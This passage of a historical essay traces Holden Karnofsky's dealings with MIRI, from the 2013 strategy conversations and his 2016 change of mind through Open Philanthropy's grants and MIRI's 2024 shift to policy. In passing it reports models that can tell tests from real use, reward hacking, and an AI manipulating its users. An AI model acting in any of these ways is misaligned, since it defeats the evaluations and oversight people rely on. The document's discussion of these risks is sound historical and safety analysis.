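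Donors may have had more influence by saying what they wanted. Muehlhauser wrote in July that the institute's supporters were "(understandably) anxious" to see a shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research. One donor replied in the comments that he did not want to dictate the institute's work, but that he liked to see some direct research behind its recruiting. Karnofsky had made the same complaint two months earlier on the site where many of these supporters gathered, so some of them had very likely read it. But Muehlhauser also wrote in July that he had been fighting for this shift since he became Executive Director, six months before Karnofsky's essay appeared.

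### What the evaluation can and cannot explain

Few of the institute's documents link any change to Karnofsky. *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* mentions him only in connection with the two replies to his essay, which Muehlhauser counted as progress on clarifying the institute's arguments and on estimating the risk from AI. The announcement of the new name and the 2013 strategy don't mention him. An organization may not like to credit a critic, so these omissions are only weak evidence that he didn't cause the changes. But Muehlhauser had publicly agreed with many of the complaints in May, so he had little reason to hide it if one of them had changed his plans.

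Little evidence supports the claim that the evaluation caused all the changes of 2013. The institute had decided to separate rationality training nine months before the evaluation and had begun to repair its accounts five months before. An outside offer led to the sale of the Summit, and the sale led to the new name.

More plausibly, the evaluation hastened changes already under way. Muehlhauser was a new director with no management experience, trying to reform an organization whose founder was still its best-known member. A detailed public critique by a respected outsider could have made it easier for him to push reforms through, particularly in mid-2012, when the institute had to decide whether to part with its conference. But nobody seems to have recorded such an effect at the time, and the changes did not obviously speed up. Two months after the essay, Muehlhauser thought the institute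 was a bit behind where he had hoped.

The effect on how the institute explained itself is much easier to establish. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser would not have written their replies without the essay. Muehlhauser's reply gave a fuller account of the theft and made a case for the institute's work that did not depend on a hard takeoff, while the institute's research summary still relied on one. Even this effect may not have lasted long. In 2013 MIRI spent little on expository papers and left much of the explaining to Bostrom, although Karnofsky's first complaint about the organization had been that its arguments were unclear.

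Much of the resemblance between the complaints and the reforms probably arose because Muehlhauser and Karnofsky noticed the same problems. Muehlhauser recalled that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived in April 2011, with a great many problems to fix. Karnofsky saw some of these from the outside, and the two men would tend to recommend the same changes whether or not either influenced the other.

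## Karnofsky's later change of mind and the grants to MIRI

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI after it turned to mathematics. In October 2013 he asked its leaders for a meeting because he had often discussed MIRI's strategy with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, and all three thought the strategy was bad. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt a graduate student in computer science there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript, begins with Karnofsky admitting that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

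### The strategy conversation of October 2013

Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing results to some AGI project 30 years later and making its machine safe. He thought the developers would have to care about safety from the start and design the whole system around it. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He also said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Together, these views strengthen Karnofsky's old objection that the theory might prove irrelevant. If the theory helps only projects built around it, and the fastest projects are built some other way, it will be of little use to them.

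Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust, and that logic-based approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only as far as its assumptions held. Suppose a machine has passed *n* independent tests, and nobody knew anything about its failure rate beforehand. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that it fails the next test is 1/(*n* + 2), which is just under 0.1% after 1,000 successes. But the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent machine would face choices that had not come up in any test, so its good record would be little evidence of how it would handle them.

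Steinhardt was right about the method, since developers built today's leading models with statistical learning. Yudkowsky's worry about changed circumstances also still applies. Developers now find that some models can tell a test from real use, which makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior in real use.

They also disagreed about an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which a machine built to make people happy learns to count smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible, according to the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they co-wrote with others in 2016, treats "reward hacking" as a practical problem for machine learning. In reward hacking, a machine scores well without doing what its designers wanted. This is a much milder failure than a universe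 of smiling faces, but both happen because the score leaves out part of what people meant.

### Tools, and the 50 extra years

Karnofsky now accepted that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems MIRI cared about, if they turned out to matter. He thought people should solve them later, with the help of better AI, in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast by then to leave time for this, and that the AI might not be both safe and very helpful.

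When Steinhardt described a system that simply answers questions, Yudkowsky said people might be able to build one without goals, but that it would take about 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who had taken Yudkowsky to mean that such a machine would be unsafe or incoherent. Yudkowsky explained that he expected people and AI systems to build AGI together. A system without goals could not have design goals, so human programmers would have to do all of that work themselves. Steinhardt answered that programmers already have software to help them. Amodei mentioned compilers, and Steinhardt mentioned programs that help write and check proofs.

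This turned part of the 2012 dispute into a question about the order of events. AI systems now help build their successors, as both men expected. The systems that help most are agents, which is closer to Yudkowsky's forecast, but the question-answering systems came first and took far less than an extra 50 years.

Amodei also suggested that an AI store as little as possible between steps, which might give it less opportunity to manipulate its users. Google Maps, for example, can forget everything after each request and plan the rest of the trip from the driver's current location. Yudkowsky replied that if a machine can design an airliner's wing, forget everything, and then design a fuselage that fits the wing, it can also work out the same manipulation again. His reply shows that forgetting doesn't remove a motive. But forgetting might still prevent schemes that depend on notes from an earlier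 step, so Amodei's precaution could be useful alongside others.

The two sides also disagreed about other researchers. Karnofsky thought that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", a willingness to choose problems by their importance, and that they would do good work if someone got them interested. He and Amodei expected rallying people behind safety to be fairly easy, while Yudkowsky expected it to be hard. Amodei and Steinhardt thought that a description in plain English would be enough for academics, who are trained to turn such descriptions into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before handing it over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supports Amodei and Steinhardt's view, because it described its problems mostly in words and many machine learning researchers took them up. However, its problems were different from MIRI's and perhaps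 easier to explain.

### The conversation of January 2014

On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again to discuss existential risk. They spent much of the first nine pages of the transcript discovering that they used the term differently. Karnofsky (2014) explained in his summary in *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* that he had meant events that would kill everyone more or less at once. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky meant anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential, including a civilization that survives but never spreads beyond Earth.

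Karnofsky and Muehlhauser agreed that their main disagreement was over how much anyone can know about the future. Karnofsky thought people had been very bad at predicting the course of history but good at simply doing useful things, so he wanted to investigate several possible catastrophes while continuing to help people in ordinary ways. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on "something weird", such as a self-improving AI, and thought general prosperity would not prepare anyone for it.

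They differed even about economic growth. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that growth speeds up work on AI more than work on Friendliness, because many teams can work on AI at once while Friendliness work has to proceed step by step. They were much less sure of this than of their other views. Karnofsky thought a richer and more peaceful world would handle any danger better. He also said in the full transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) that AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". He had not put it so strongly in 2012, and this disagreement with MIRI is larger than the one about tools.

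Even so, Karnofsky was already leaning towards spending money on the problem. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers like AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has", meaning the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which worked closely with GiveWell. He said existential risks looked like a great opportunity because they had far too little funding, but he wanted to look into more causes before deciding.

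Karnofsky would not have put all the money into AI. Suppose a donor gives a 20% probability to the view that work on AI could save billions of lives, and 80% to the view that only direct help does any good. Multiplying probabilities by lives would lead the donor to give every dollar to AI. Karnofsky preferred to give each view weight roughly in proportion to its plausibility, so that the view with the most lives at stake did not automatically determine where all the money went. All three men agreed that every explicit rule for such cases seemed to have problems.

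Near the end of one exchange, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether their whole disagreement stemmed from different expectations about how AI would develop. Karnofsky thought that was possible. In an edited e-mail exchange from the same months, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) returned to the value of the far future. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been somewhat tight-lipped about it. He said this was because he found his view hard to express in his questioners' terms, not for public relations reasons.

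### Why the experts had been silent

In September 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had gone from being skeptical of supporting work on AI risk to advocating it. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) is a summary, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is the longer version.

For years, Karnofsky had thought the most important fact about MIRI was that so few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He had assumed that any topic this important would have its own experts, and that if they said nothing, they probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to explain them. His best guess in 2012 was that these counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents.

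An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose experts either have good counterarguments or have never looked into the matter, and both seem equally likely at first. If experts are 90% likely to say nothing in the first case and only 30% likely in the second, their silence raises the probability that they have good counterarguments to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if experts who have never looked are also 90% likely to say nothing, the probability stays at 50% and their silence isn't evidence for either explanation.

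Karnofsky changed his mind in stages. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger. His team began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that people were neglecting something worth doing.

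Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Reports from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 then persuaded him that there were no strong unpublished counterarguments. He did not treat the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because it was worded so broadly.

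Karnofsky had predicted that experts had a refutation. Although popularity does not make a book's arguments correct, a famous book gave those experts a good reason to publish their refutation. Their failure to produce one in 2014 was much better evidence against his prediction than their silence in 2011, when most of them had probably never heard of the institute.

He concluded that no academic field could be considered the authority on AI risk, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Muehlhauser had made a similar point to him in 2012, saying that the world lacked experts on the whole problem.

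### Tools, feedback and Pascal's mugging in 2016

Karnofsky also lost some of his confidence in tool AI, for two reasons. One was that he had not seen any AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents to argue against Bostrom. This is good evidence that the distinction did not explain the researchers' earlier silence, but weak evidence against the distinction itself, since by his own account most of them had not thought about the subject.

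His other, better reason was that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make it easier and faster to build an agent than a tool. Both methods also seemed to produce systems whose workings people could hardly follow, whereas he had assumed in 2012 that people could generally see how a tool had reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

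His third change was about feedback loops. He had once been pessimistic about nearly any project without quick feedback on its results. A scan of 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy surprised him, because many had gone largely as planned, with little feedback. He was also impressed by research institutions such as Bell Labs, which had produced great value with little competition or accountability, and by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reached views far ahead of his time through fairly simple reasoning.

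Karnofsky recognized an obvious weakness in these examples. People remember Bentham partly because later generations agreed with him, and thinkers who reasoned just as simply and went wrong are mostly forgotten. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by checking how badly famous scientists had erred outside their own fields. He found fewer bad errors than he expected, but everyone he checked was still famous for having been right about something.

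He also admitted that for some time he had thought Pascal's mugging, the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, was the main disagreement between him and most of MIRI's supporters, "even though MIRI itself was the source" of the term and consistently opposed such arguments. He learned from getting to know MIRI's staff and Bostrom's group that they usually claimed a probability of at least 1% or 10% for the events that worried them. He had reported MIRI's opposition correctly in 2012, but he seems to have let his arguments with its supporters shape his view of the whole dispute.

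Karnofsky kept many of his earlier views. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it was logical and had no obvious flaw. He also still believed that many people concerned with AI risk gave too little weight to feedback, and that it was very reasonable for donors with little time to support GiveWell's top charities. He did not withdraw his criticisms of the institute in 2012, though he wrote that MIRI had since improved its operations and addressed some of those criticisms, especially the one about its lack of focus. He did not revisit his two estimates of more than 90%.

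He had accepted a much broader version of the cause than the one he had criticized. Earlier that year, he had announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that "transformative AI" would be a major priority. He defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition requires neither a hard takeoff nor a utility function, so he could adopt it without giving up his doubts about either.

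### The review behind the first grant

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, recommended its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for one year. This was about equal to the institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest ever and hoped it would help double the research team.

Open Philanthropy said it had made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research". It had found the work especially hard to evaluate, so it had arranged an extensive review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI had picked as among its best. All five belonged to MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, which continued the 2013 program and concerned how an ideal agent should reason about its own conclusions, mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and its decisions.

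Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and several outside reviewers read the work and compared the five results with what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers included Amodei and Steinhardt, who had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013.

According to an abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its main conclusions were that MIRI's research agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other kinds of research, and that it was unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed, and every leading model still uses deep learning.

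This is a more precise version of Karnofsky's objection that the theory would prove irrelevant. In 2012 he had argued that unknown future tools would make it obsolete, while the 2016 reviewers could say which method would make it obsolete and by when. He had also complained that the institute avoided tests, but by 2016 MIRI had submitted its best work to outside experts, who were mostly unimpressed.

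Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because it thought MIRI's research might improve and the grant could increase the supply of research on AI safety. It also gave MIRI credit for describing the value alignment problem so early. None of these reasons depends on the Agent Foundations agenda succeeding. They resemble Muehlhauser's case in 2012, which relied more on building a field of experts than on any one theory.

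MIRI disputed the verdict on its approach. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, written after the review, explains that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new methods with a firmer theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time. If that was right, research suited to deep learning would be easier to use but might not solve the problem. The review could not settle this, because nobody had yet tested either kind of method on an AI as capable as the ones that worried MIRI.

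### Larger grants from 2017 to 2020

The first grant was small partly because Open Philanthropy feared that a large one would look like a strong endorsement when it had made few other grants in the field. A year later it recommended $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the earlier doubts about the approach and the technical quality of the research. In the meantime, a well-regarded machine learning researcher had written a very favorable review of a new MIRI result called logical induction.

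Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each probability works like the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The method sets these prices so that no reasonably fast betting strategy can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose that one digit of π in ten is a 7, with no pattern that a fast program can find. If the method priced a contract that pays $1 when a given digit is a 7 at 20 cents forever, a trader could keep selling these contracts at an average gain of 10 cents each, and the total gain would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents for digits that are too hard to calculate in time.

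This improved on the result of MIRI's first workshop in 2012, which had shown that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them. The new method calculates them, but far too slowly for practical use. It also does not address what goals a machine should have, so the favorable review was stronger evidence that MIRI could do good research than that this research would make AI safe.

The table lists the grants for general support.

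| Awarded | Amount | Period | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Possible improvement, early work on the problem and a larger supply of research, despite strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Renewal and increase |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Supplement to the 2017 grant, for research, workshops, internships and a summer program |
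| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Same pros and cons as before; a committee set the amount |

These grants total about $14.6 million. A separate $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy paid for three- to six-month stipends so that programmers could leave their jobs and retrain for work on AI safety.

The last two general grants less clearly reflect Karnofsky's own opinion. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and that it had set the final amount by combining the judgments of a committee on effective altruism, the movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. The increase in funding therefore doesn't show that anyone had come to accept Agent Foundations.

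About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Good Ventures provided the rest. MIRI later noted that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

Including the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that donors should withhold money to give the institute a reason to improve. An organization he led could now withhold more money than all of MIRI's other donors combined, but it chose to increase its funding.

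### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell on what became Open Philanthropy's research, and Nate Soares succeeded him. In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research alongside Agent Foundations, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default because it feared that some of them might help people build dangerous AI. Its staff had raised the same worry against commercial products in 2011. The policy also made outside checking much harder, so the largest grants supported work that the public was less able to judge than the five results of 2016.

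At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that its new research had not progressed as hoped and that it was looking for another strategy. In late 2021 it organized long written debates about how hard the problem was. Karnofsky, Tallinn and Shulman took part, according to an introduction reproduced in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought researchers were very unlikely to learn to control machines smarter than people in time to prevent human extinction, and it called for an international effort to suspend work on the most advanced AI. Later that year it parted with the team still working on Agent Foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's governance researchers also published a draft international agreement that would limit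 how much computing power anyone could use to train a model.

MIRI thus gave up the plan that Karnofsky had criticized, mainly because it thought time was running out rather than because it had come to prefer the tools he favored. Its new aim has something in common with his 2012 answer to the problem of reckless programmers, which was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

### Amodei, Karnofsky and Anthropic

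Amodei joined the exchange in a phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn in May 2011. One topic was who was likely to advance AI. Amodei suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might find something within a few years that changed everyone's idea of intelligent systems, and he wondered whether the institute's work would then still be relevant. Tallinn doubted that any such company would do this, except possibly Google. He expected more from neuroscientists and startups devoted to AGI.

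Amodei also read a draft of the 2012 essay. Karnofsky thanked him and the other reviewers, and noted that they did not necessarily agree with it. Amodei later worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy until 2023, when he began to work directly on AI safety. That March he published a summary of a long exchange with Soares that returned to the argument of 2013. Soares thought that training an AI to do important scientific research, including research on AI safety, would almost certainly give it dangerous goals unless someone found new ways to prevent this. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods. He was now willing to consider systems that pursued goals, and no longer relied on the AI being a tool.

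In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where he has worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for matching safety measures to the abilities of its models. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. He now helps manage the risks of agents, which Anthropic sells and which he once hoped developers would put off building.

In an October 2025 interview on the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that AI safety work had changed completely. It used to be mostly theory and persuasion, with little feedback, and it now offered many concrete projects with clear goals. For example, researchers can train a model to have a particular fault and then see which methods detect it. He had found this kind of work missing in 2012, and it became possible because companies built powerful systems first. Such tests can show whether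 a safety method works on today's models, but the next models may be capable of things that no earlier test covered. Yudkowsky made this point about statistical guarantees in 2013.
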